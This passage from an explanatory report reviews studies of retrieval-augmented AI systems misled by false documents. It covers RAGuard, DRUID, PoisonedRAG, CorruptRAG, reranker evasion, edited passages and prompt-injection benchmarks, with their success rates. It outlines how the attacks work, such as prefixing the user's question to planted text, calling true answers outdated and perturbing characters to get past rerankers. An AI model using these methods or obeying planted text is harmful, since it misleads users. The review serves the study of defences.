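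GPT-4 also relied on the document less when the prompt told it to use its judgement than when the prompt told it to follow the document strictly. Wu and colleagues then compared the model's confidence in its two answers and kept the one that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but also made the model reject more correct documents.

Wu and colleagues deliberately filled the test with wrong documents, so, as they point out, these percentages are not error rates for real assistants. The questions also needed only a single fact and no reasoning across sources.

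### Natural misinformation

Zeng and colleagues used text that nobody had edited for the experiment. Their test set, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. About half the claims are true. For each claim, the researchers searched Google using terms suggested by GPT-4 and collected the top Reddit posts, for a total of 16,331 documents.

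Eight models judged whether each claim was true or false, first without documents and then with one or five documents that a search had picked from the whole collection. The prompt included a warning that the text might be irrelevant or wrong. In a further test, the models received only documents labelled "misleading".

| Model | No documents | One document | Five documents | Only "misleading" documents |
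|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

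Every model did worse with retrieval than without it. The only two models from 2025 were DeepSeek R1, which lost 12.2 points with five documents, and o4-mini, which lost 0.5. Zeng and colleagues report no error bars, but even with all 2,648 claims, a score like o4-mini's would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so its loss could easily be chance.

Retrieval had little chance to help in RAGuard because the collection contained only Reddit posts, 72.5% of which were unrelated to the truth of the claim they were collected for. A public assistant asked about the same claim could find PolitiFact's own article or official statistics. The results therefore show that searching a poor collection can be worse than not searching, which matters to a company that fills its help bot with forum posts, but they don't show that web search makes political answers worse.

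The "misleading" label also needs care because it is based on GPT-4's answers. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 one document at a time and asked whether, based on that document, it agreed with the claim. They labelled the document supporting if the answer matched PolitiFact's verdict and misleading if it contradicted the verdict. They chose this method to find text that misleads language models, whether or not it would mislead a person. By this method, 11.1% of the documents were misleading and 16.4% were supporting, and 29.8% of the claims had at least one misleading document.

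Zeng and colleagues picked the misleading documents because they had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so similar models' low scores in the last column of the table are partly a result of the selection. The column still shows that the other models share many of GPT-4's weaknesses. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated the labelling on a sample, their agreement with GPT-4 on supporting and misleading documents was 0.79 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

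The label is even harder to interpret because GPT-4 was instructed to answer "agree" if the document supported the claim "even indirectly". A reader who knew that a claim was false would still have to answer "agree" for a post that argued for it. The label therefore records which way GPT-4 thought a post leaned, and does not prove that GPT-4 believed the post.

The 11.1% also does not measure how much misinformation there is on Reddit, because some of the "misleading" posts are accurate. One gives correct job figures for 2024, which a model wrongly used to reject a claim about the 2000s. Models also treated the question "Is it normal to be taxed this much?" as evidence of a tax rise, and used a post about $300 million to support a claim about $300 billion.

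The comparison between no documents and one or five is the sounder result because it does not depend on the "misleading" label. When the search returned one document, that document was "misleading" for 21.3% of the claims. When it returned five, at least one was "misleading" for 44.8%. Yet four of the eight models did slightly better with five documents than with one, perhaps because useful posts also appeared more often.

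Zeng and colleagues also compared the models with people. Four students judged 64 claims, first without a document and then with one. The two who knew little about politics improved, while the two with more expertise stayed about as accurate. With so few people, this mainly shows that the task is possible. Supporting documents also outnumbered misleading ones in the sample, 36 to 20, so a reader who trusted every document would often have been right.

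### Raising the share of false passages

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) varied the amount of misinformation while keeping the number of passages the same. Yigit-Sert gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with three passages per question, of which zero to three were false. Both models date from 2024, so this recent study also adds to the evidence on older models.

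GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly without any passages, and Llama 3.1 answered 49. The table shows how often each model then got one of those questions wrong.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

As the top row shows, GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 right answers even when none of the passages was meant to be false. It lost three more with one false passage and 14 more with three. Most of the losses therefore came from adding passages at all.

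How Yigit-Sert built the "clean" passages helps explain this. Software searched Wikipedia for the question together with its correct answer, picked the best matches, and kept the first three or four sentences of each. Nobody checked that those sentences contained the answer. Some were probably off-topic or distracting, and the prompt included an instruction to use them.

Many of the errors in the top row may also have been failures to answer. Yigit-Sert counted a reply as wrong if it did not state the correct fact, and rated each reply's confidence from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's wrong replies averaged 1.6 points higher in confidence with three false passages than with none. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong replies to clean passages can have averaged at most about 0.4, so most must have been hedged. A customer told that the documents do not settle the question goes without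 a good answer but is not misled.

Wrong replies were more definite when the passages were false. One model correctly answered that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, both without passages and with clean ones, but answered 97 billion when given two or three false passages. Counting wrong answers therefore understates the harm from false text, because a confident falsehood is more likely to mislead the user than a vague reply.

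The false passages were closer to planted falsehoods than to ordinary mistakes. Llama 3.1 wrote them, following instructions to contradict the correct answer subtly and sound like an encyclopedia. One person judged all the replies, and the differences between neighbouring rows come from only a few questions. The general rise is better supported, since Yigit-Sert's statistical test gave a probability of 0.004 or less that such differences would arise by chance.

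### Real search results and synthetic conflicts

Adoption rates measured in the laboratory with artificial passages may not apply to real systems if those passages differ from what a search engine returns. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They searched Google and Bing for each of 1,329 claims, most of them from fact-checking sites in several countries, and used software to pick the most relevant parts of the pages they found. Two people judged whether each of the resulting 5,490 passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it open. They named the dataset DRUID.

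They compared it with two synthetic datasets that researchers often use to study conflicts. In CounterFact, a passage can be as short as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC", which contradicts a model's knowledge that he worked for Google. ConflictQA has longer passages, many of them written by a language model to support or contradict a given answer.

Real passages were much less direct than synthetic ones. About half of those in DRUID lacked enough information to settle the claim, whereas every passage in the synthetic sets had enough. Half of the CounterFact passages repeated the claim word for word, compared with 5% in DRUID. About 52% of the DRUID passages contained hedging phrases, compared with 40% in ConflictQA and almost none in CounterFact.

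Real passages also contradicted the model less often. Among passages that supported a claim, 58% in DRUID conflicted with what Llama 3.1 8B had answered on its own, compared with 97% in CounterFact. The DRUID rate is still high, but fact-checkers choose disputed claims, so ordinary questions may produce fewer conflicts.

To measure how far a passage changes a model's answer, Hagström and colleagues compare the probability of each possible reply before and after the model sees it:

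ΔP = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before) if the probability rises

ΔP = (P_after − P_before) / P_before if it falls

The formula gives the change as a share of the largest change possible. In one example, a passage refuted a claim, and Llama's probability for "False" rose from 0.69 to 0.84. That is a rise of 0.15 out of a possible 0.31, so ΔP is 0.48. Hagström and colleagues combine the results for "True", "False" and "None" into one score, which is positive if the model moves towards what the passage supports and negative if it moves away.

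On the synthetic sets, Llama and a second model, Pythia 6.9B, followed supporting passages much more readily than refuting ones, and often moved away from a refuting passage's claim. With real passages, they rarely did this, and the gap between supporting and refuting text was smaller. Much of the models' resistance to correction came from how the synthetic passages were made, so the synthetic results alone would overstate it.

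It is less clear whether models rely more on synthetic text overall. With a prompt that included three worked examples, Llama's average score was 0.84 on DRUID, 0.74 on CounterFact and 0.71 on ConflictQA. With a simpler prompt and no examples, the scores were 0.34, 0.57 and 0.56, so DRUID went from highest to lowest. Hagström and colleagues had tuned the first prompt on DRUID passages to make the models use the text as much as possible. That prompt also asked Llama whether the evidence supported the claim, while the simpler one asked whether the claim was true. Pythia relied less on DRUID than on ConflictQA with either prompt. Both models are old and small, so their scores may not apply to current models, but the choice of prompt could also affect the results of similar tests.

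No single feature of a real passage was a good predictor of whether the models would follow it. Length, hedging, references to other sources and similarity to the claim all had weak effects. The models followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more readily, perhaps because such pages address the claim directly and argue plainly against it. An experiment that changes one feature at a time could miss the effect of such a combination.

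For these reasons, a laboratory adoption rate applies only to the kind of case tested. GPT-4o's 61% in *ClashEval* comes from cases where the model could already answer correctly without the document and was shown a single document with a definite wrong value. Suppose a survey found that 10% of questions about Marlow's brought up some conflicting page. Multiplying that by 61% would suggest that about 6% of customers get a wrong answer, but this estimate would be unreliable if many of those pages only hinted at a different refund period or appeared next to the shop's own policy. The true rate could also be higher, because the model can't answer questions about Marlow's correctly from its training alone. A usable estimate requires measuring exposure and adoption on the same passages, with the same prompt and model.

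## Experiments with text planted by an attacker

A planted falsehood can mislead a user only if the search fetches it and the language model then repeats it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In the formula for expected harm, the retrieval condition determines f and the generation condition determines a. Such experiments don't measure c, the share of questions for which planted text exists, because the researchers plant the text themselves.

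### Measuring retrieval and adoption

For retrieval, researchers count the planted passages among those the system fetched. Precision is the share of fetched passages that are planted, recall is the share of planted passages that the system fetched, and a single score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If researchers plant five passages for a question and the system fetches five, all three numbers are the same.

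For adoption, most studies report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. The rate covers the whole process, so it is roughly f multiplied by a. A low rate may mean that the search missed the planted passages or that the model did not use them.

Zou and colleagues also tested the two conditions separately, by planting only the part of each passage that matched the question or only the part with the false claim. On Natural Questions, passages with only the matching part made up all of the retrieved text, but PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the false answer 3% of the time. Passages with only the false claim made up 48% of the retrieved text and led to the false answer 69% of the time. Passages with both parts made up 96% of the retrieved text and led to the false answer 97% of the time.

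On HotpotQA, however, the false claim alone made up 99% of the retrieved context, and the attack succeeded every time. A plainly written false paragraph, which an honest author could write by mistake, can therefore be enough without the matching part. This probably happens when little else in the corpus is close to the question.

Software usually scores these attacks by checking whether the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, so it can miscount. In one case, GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in this one. The software counted this as a success for the attacker. When people checked the replies, they put the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions at 92%, compared with the software's 97%.

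### PoisonedRAG

Most later work on planted falsehoods starts from the attack that Zou and colleagues designed. The attacker knows the exact question and has chosen a false answer, but cannot read the corpus or use the language model. The attacker also has no access to the search tool in the "black-box" version, but has a copy of its search model in the "white-box" version, which is realistic if the system uses a publicly available model.

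The researchers used three corpora, with 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS MARCO, which is built from web pages. They picked 100 questions from each set and planted five passages per question. The system retrieved five passages for each question.

In the black-box version, the false answer appeared in 97% of PaLM 2's replies on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Across all eight models, which date from 2023 or earlier, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Giving the attacker a copy of the search model made little difference.

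A corpus of millions of passages gives almost no protection against five planted ones, because the search picks the passages closest to the question regardless of how many unrelated ones there are. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the black-box attack still succeeded 94 to 100% of the time.

The headline rates describe an extreme case, though. With five passages planted and five fetched, nearly everything the model read came from the attacker. In a further test, the researchers varied how many of the five fetched passages were planted:

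| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| Two | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| Three | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Four | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Five | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one of the five passages was planted, the attack succeeded about half the time, even though the planted passage was in the minority. This is probably because the other four passages, though genuine, were seldom useful. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. If a question retrieves at most one correct passage, a single planted passage already matches or outnumbers the correct ones.

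Fetching more text made the attack less successful but did not stop it. When the system fetched 50 passages, about five of them planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

### Adding more true passages

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added true passages to the corpus to test how much the attack depends on a shortage of good evidence. They ran 13 attacks on five question sets, with GPT-4o-mini as the model and five fetched passages. The table shows the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack.

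| Question set | Original corpus | Five true passages added per question | Thirty true passages added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) | 91% | 21% | 4% |

Even on the original corpora, most of these rates are lower than those in the first study, partly because GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the planted passages, often failed to make them convincing. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead, success rates on Natural Questions were about 20% higher.

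In the original Natural Questions corpus, most questions retrieved only one passage with the correct answer. Adding true passages made the attack less successful, partly because they took up places in the retrieved context. The F1 score for planted passages fell from 96% to 48% with five true passages added, and to 19% with thirty. The true passages also gave the model clear evidence for the right answer. With thirty added, about one retrieved passage in five was still planted, but GPT-4o-mini gave the false answer only 3% of the time. PaLM 2 gave it 48% of the time with the same share of planted passages, when the other passages were mostly less helpful.

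This test favored the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added passages to support that answer, and the researchers put the user's question at the start of each one, the same method PoisonedRAG uses to get its passages retrieved. Few real pages match a question that well, although a shop's FAQ may come close.

Some attacks also held up better than PoisonedRAG. As true passages were added, the success rate of one version of CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated, fell from 88% to 50% and then 20% on Natural Questions. On MS MARCO, it was still 44% with thirty true passages added. A claim that something has changed is hard for a model to reject because it explains why the other passages give a different answer.

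An attacker may also want the system to give no answer. On the original Natural Questions corpus, passages with an instruction to refuse worked 85% of the time, but only 3% of the time with five true passages added.

The system's design also affected how well the attacks worked. They were less effective in conversations over several turns, where the system rewrites each question before it searches, because the planted passages matched the original wording. They were also less effective when the system searched only if the model seemed to need help. Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models, including GPT-4.1, on the original corpus. All were vulnerable, but Claude was much more resistant than the others.

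### Systems that re-sort their search results

Many systems in use re-sort their search results with a second model, a reranker. The original PoisonedRAG tests didn't include one. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added one in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. They planted five passages for each of 500 questions, and their system fetched 100 candidates, re-sorted them and kept the top five.

With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. It reduced the success rates of other attacks even more, from 67.2% to 2.4% for planted instructions and from 85.8% to 3.0% for the simpler version of CorruptRAG. The reranker also made the system slightly more accurate when nobody was attacking it.

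Unlike the basic search, a reranker reads the question and the passage together, so it can detect a question attached to text that doesn't fit. Yang and colleagues trained theirs only on ordinary examples without planted text. They also added the user's question to every candidate before scoring, which removed the advantage that planted passages gained from repeating it. A system without this step may get less protection from its reranker.

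They then designed an attack to get past rerankers. A language model wrote the planted passages to read more like good reference text, and the success rate rose to 63.0%. An attacker with a copy of the reranker could raise it to 72.2%, PoisonedRAG's level without a reranker, by changing about 1% of the characters. With only one planted passage per question, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO.

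Existing defences gave partial protection at best. A filter called TrustRAG reduced the stronger attack's success rate from 72.2% to 48.0%, and RobustRAG, which relies on most passages being clean, reduced it only to 69.2%. Both made the system several times slower.

A reranker scores passages on relevance and coherence, so it mainly catches planted text that is badly disguised. To get past it, an attacker has to write a clear, focused page on the user's exact question, which will look much like a page with an honest mistake. The three small models in these tests came out in 2024, so current models may reject more of the passages that the reranker misses.

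### Editing passages after the search

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested what a model does with false text it is given, but did not test retrieval. The attacker in this study can change passages after the search has chosen them, for example by breaking into the store where a system keeps its documents. Software edited the passages by swapping a name, changing a number, or adding a word such as "never".

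The model was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that runs on an ordinary laptop. It received three passages per question and was instructed to answer only from them. The study produced 1,911 answers to 37 questions, including control runs.

| Passages edited out of three | Fooled | Repeated the false detail | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| One | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
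| Two | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Three | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

"Fooled" here covers every case in which the model answered correctly with the original passages but not with the edited ones, even if it only replied that it lacked information. The third column is closer to the adoption rate, and it never exceeds 23.5%. When all three passages were edited, the model mostly stopped answering.

The columns also overlap, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail also gave no definite answer. Such a reply might say that the documents place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, then add that they don't contain enough information. A careful reader would probably treat that as a warning, but someone reading quickly might remember only the false location.

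The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few questions. The 95% confidence interval for three edited passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rise from zero is well supported, because the "none" row comes from 418 runs in which the editing software found nothing it could change in the passages.

An earlier version of this study ranked the three kinds of edit by how often they fooled the model, with swapped names first and added negations last. Fasolino withdrew the ranking after finding that the software often failed to make the intended edits. For example, it could change a number only if the passage contained one. When it was supposed to edit all three passages, it did so in 6% of cases for number changes, 29% for name swaps and 37% for negations. The ranking had therefore compared different amounts of false text as well as different kinds. In the new data, no two kinds of edit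 differ reliably in how often they fool the model.

A rounding error had also spoiled the earlier baseline. The code always edited at least one passage, even when set to edit none, so the results labelled as clean came from runs that included a false passage. A published attack rate can depend on details like this, and many studies of planted text don't check how much false text reached the model.

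In the control runs, the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages and 77.6% with the original ones. When Fasolino gave it three true passages on other subjects, it declined to answer all 147 times. Developers tell models to rely on the documents to prevent invented answers, but in this prompt that rule also stopped the model from using its training to reject a false passage.

### Planted instructions and current models

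Planted instructions worked very well on older models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the original Natural Questions corpus, a black-box version of the attack made GPT-4o-mini give the attacker's answer 94% of the time. The leading models of 2026 resist such attacks much better, at least in the tests their developers publish.

Many of the attacks in current tests come from public competitions. One three-week contest, run with leading laboratories and government institutes from Britain and the United States, offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made more than 240,000 attempts, of which just over 8,000 (about 3%) succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the model carry out a harmful task within one turn and meet conditions on the final reply, such as hiding from the user what the model had done.

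The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark of this kind with Anthropic and the British and American institutes. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in mid-2026, followed the planted instruction in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

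The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 15-attempt rates of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, two other Anthropic models. In a separate test where Opus 5 controlled a web browser, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be about 2%. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for planted instructions.

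Attack success rates vary widely with the setting. In a coding test of Opus 4.8, a tool that adapts its attacks to the model's responses succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, VentureBeat reports. Extra safeguards around the model lowered this to 2.09%. Both rates are well above the model's 0.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a low score on that benchmark doesn't rule out a higher rate against an attacker who adapts.

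Attack success rates varied even more for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

Nearly all these figures describe Anthropic's models, and most come from its own system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. They may not hold for other companies' assistants, or for the cheaper and older models that many services use. In late 2025 Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and attacks on those two rivals succeeded up to 92% of the time. All three models have since been replaced.

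### One attempt and many attempts

In the same test of Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A series of attempts counts as successful if any one of them works.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

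1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The actual figures are lower, especially for a hundred, so the attempts can't all have had the same independent chance of success. Some cases were probably much harder than others. For example, if attacks always failed in 37% of cases and had a 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest, the overall success rate would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan found.

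Which figure applies to an ordinary user depends on whether the attacker tested the page beforehand. When a user's assistant opens a page with a planted instruction, the attacker gets one attempt against that user. The one-attempt rate is the better guide if the attacker didn't test the page. But if the attacker tested a hundred versions on the same assistant and published the best one, the user's risk from that page could be far above the average for a single attempt.

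The number of assistants that read a planted page also matters. At a 0.2% success rate, a page read by 10,000 assistants would succeed about 20 times on average. But they would all read the same text, and those with the same model would probably respond alike, so the total for any one page could be close to zero or in the thousands.

### From the experiments to the refund question

The experiments with planted falsehoods assume that the attacker knows the question. That is reasonable for Marlow's refund period, because a rival can easily guess that people will ask about it. The rival may not guess the exact wording, but the wording matters little. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The success rate of Yang and colleagues' stronger attack fell from 72.2% to 63.8%.

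The subject of the question matters much more. Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The black-box passages turned up for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. An attacker who uses this method has to write new passages for each subject. A customer who asks whether a discontinued pair of boots fits a high instep is therefore unlikely to encounter a planted falsehood, though she may well encounter a distracting passage.

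It is less realistic to assume that the attacker can add text to the corpus and reach the top results. In all the PoisonedRAG tests, researchers added the passages directly to a fixed collection, and the system chose what to fetch only by closeness to the question. The retrieval rates of 89 to 100% in the original study therefore don't show how often people would encounter planted text on the web, where a planted page must also outrank established sites. The rates are more relevant to a help bot with a simple search over its own files, but there the attacker needs an insider or a place where the public can add text, such as customer reviews.

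Wikipedia lies somewhere in between. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could make malicious edits to 6.5% of its pages. That figure doesn't measure how often attackers make such edits or how long the edits last.

How often the true answer appears among the fetched passages depends on the question. Marlow's refund period appears on the shop's own site and perhaps on a dozen voucher sites. If most of the fetched passages give 30 days, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that an AI system would rarely repeat a planted 7-day claim. A new shop with one short returns page is more vulnerable, since its case is closer to the original corpora, where a question brought up one correct passage.

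A planted instruction can work without matching the customer's question or competing with the true answer, so her protection depends mainly on how well her assistant's model resists such instructions and on what the assistant is allowed to do.

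## Experiments that test accidental and planted errors side by side

The experiments described so far used different models, questions and documents for ordinary errors and for planted ones, so their adoption rates can't be compared directly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct comparison. They asked the same models the same health questions and changed only the document that came with each one.

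### Harmful and adversarial pages on the same health questions

The questions come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by NIST. The 2020 set has 22 usable questions about COVID-19 treatments, paired with news articles from the early months of the pandemic. The 2021 set has 27 questions about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, paired with ordinary web pages. Human assessors had already judged the pages for correctness, credibility and usefulness. A helpful page agrees with the medical consensus and a harmful page contradicts it. Amirshahi and colleagues used up to ten of each per question, for a total of 422 helpful pages and 296 harmful pages.

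The harmful pages are natural misinformation. Some of their authors may have been selling a remedy, but the pages are older than ChatGPT, so they were aimed at human readers.

The adversarial documents are planted falsehoods. Bigdeli and colleagues had used a language model to write them for a study of attacks on search rankings. Their six methods ranged from rewording an existing harmful page to inventing a new one.

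Six models answered questions with one document provided at a time. The table shows how often the two strongest models' replies agreed with the medical consensus when the question was neutrally worded. Both models have since been superseded.

| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
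| Helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page by a human author | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Harmful page, paraphrased by a model | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Harmful page, rewritten in a new style | 60.7% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| New text modelled on harmful pages about other questions | 20.5% | 25.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
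| New text modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.1% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
| New text written from only the question and the wrong answer | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

On general health, a harmful page written by a person lowered GPT-4.1's score by 51 points compared with no document. The most effective adversarial text, which Amirshahi and colleagues call "Liar", lowered it by 85. The human-written page therefore did about 60% as much damage as the worst planted text, and on COVID-19 it did about a quarter as much.

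The order was similar in all six models, which also included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a small DeepSeek model. Human-written harmful pages misled every model more often than their paraphrased and rewritten versions did, but less often than any of the three kinds of newly written text. Whether a text was planted is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will adopt its claims.

Amirshahi and colleagues think the Liar texts work best because they don't have to follow the wording of an older page, so they can be more fluent and confident. They are also written to answer the exact question, whereas most real pages are less direct and may mention a remedy only in passing. But someone who sincerely believes in toothpaste for pimples could write an equally direct page.

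Surprisingly, paraphrasing a harmful page made it less misleading, perhaps because the model softened the claims. The averages also weight questions differently, because the number of adversarial documents per question matches the number of helpful pages, not harmful ones. Small differences between these rows are therefore hard to interpret.

All six models resisted false text about COVID-19 better than false text in the other set. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more carefully on this subject because it attracted so much misinformation. The two sets also come from different sources, and news articles may state false claims less plainly than other web pages do.

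Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged which side each reply took, and a second judge agreed with it closely. The score doesn't separate replies that repeat a false claim from replies that avoid taking a side, so 100 minus the score is an upper limit on the adoption rate.

### A slanted question and a helpful document

Amirshahi and colleagues also asked each question in two slanted forms. In one, the user has heard the claim from a doctor and asks how the treatment works. In the other, the user has heard the claim but doubts it, and asks the model to agree. Each form leans towards the correct answer or away from it, depending on whether the treatment works.

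Without a document, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus on 92.5% of general health questions that leaned towards the truth, 88.9% of neutral ones and 66.7% of those that leaned away from it. The 22-point drop from neutral amounts to only six of the 27 questions. With a harmful page, the three figures fell to 50.9%, 37.7% and 32.6%. A helpful page almost removed the effect of the question's lean, since GPT-4.1 still got 93.0% right when the question leaned away from the truth.

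Amirshahi and colleagues report that this order held across models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku did best with paraphrased harmful pages when the question leaned toward a false answer. A user's mistaken belief can still do as much harm as some bad documents, even when the corpus contains no errors.

Adding one helpful document undid only part of the damage from a planted one. On general health questions that leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 got 1.7% right with a Liar document alone. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% if the helpful page came first and 45.0% if it came second, still far below the 92.5% it got right with no documents. On COVID-19 questions, when the planted text was modelled on harmful pages about the same question, adding a helpful page raised accuracy from 55% to 68% or 77%, depending on the order.

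Accuracy was much higher when a clear majority of the passages were helpful. With eight helpful passages and two bad ones, GPT-4.1 often got every question right. With two helpful passages and eight bad ones from Liar documents, it got 4.35% of the general health questions right, even when the questions leaned towards the truth. These tests were very small (4.35% is one question in 23), but the difference between the two mixtures is too large to be chance.

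### Ordinary damage to a knowledge base

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) compared different kinds of ordinary error in equal amounts. They turned each of 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 academic subjects, into a short reference article that states the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku then made twelve damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity.

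For each test, a filter limited the search to one kind and level of damage, and the system fetched five passages. Every model therefore received the same share of damaged text, regardless of the kind of damage. The table gives accuracy on 700 questions, averaged over the three levels.

| Passages | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
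| None | 78.6% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Undamaged | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Off-topic sentences added | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Number mistyped | 96.2% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Contradiction added | 89.2% | 51.0% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Right answer replaced by a wrong one | 74.7% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

Yang, Ma and Du present all four kinds of error as accidents. Mistyped numbers stand for scanning and data-entry errors. Off-topic sentences stand for the clutter that builds up in old files, though the paper calls this "relevance poisoning" even with no attacker involved. Replaced answers stand for outdated or wrongly entered facts, and contradictions stand for the conflicts that arise when a collection draws on several sources.

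An attacker would have little use for the two mild kinds of error, but the two severe kinds are what an attacker would write. An appended statement that a different answer is correct closely resembles CorruptRAG, the attack that presents the truth as outdated. The benchmark can't show that hostile text is worse than accidental text, because the same passage could be either. It does show that ordinary errors differ greatly in their effect. Replacing the answer lowered scores by 25 to 71 points, while adding off-topic sentences lowered them by at most five.

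Off-topic text did little harm here, where the article still contained the right answer and the added sentences did not suggest a wrong one. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier experiments, in which distracting passages did real harm.

When the right answer in the documents was replaced with a wrong one, all five models did worse than with no documents. Opus 4.6 fell only four points, while Qwen3-32B fell 53, even though Qwen had done better without documents. So knowing more answers didn't make a model better at rejecting wrong ones. Moderate contradictions often lowered accuracy more than obvious ones. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions and 56.1% with obvious ones, though no person had checked the severity labels.

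In a further test without the filter, about 79% of the fetched passages were damaged, but Opus 4.6 got 95.0% right and Llama got 74.7%. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because only one of the four kinds of damage removes the right answer from the article.

These models had probably seen the exam questions in training, which would have helped them reject wrong answers.

### Questions with more than one right answer

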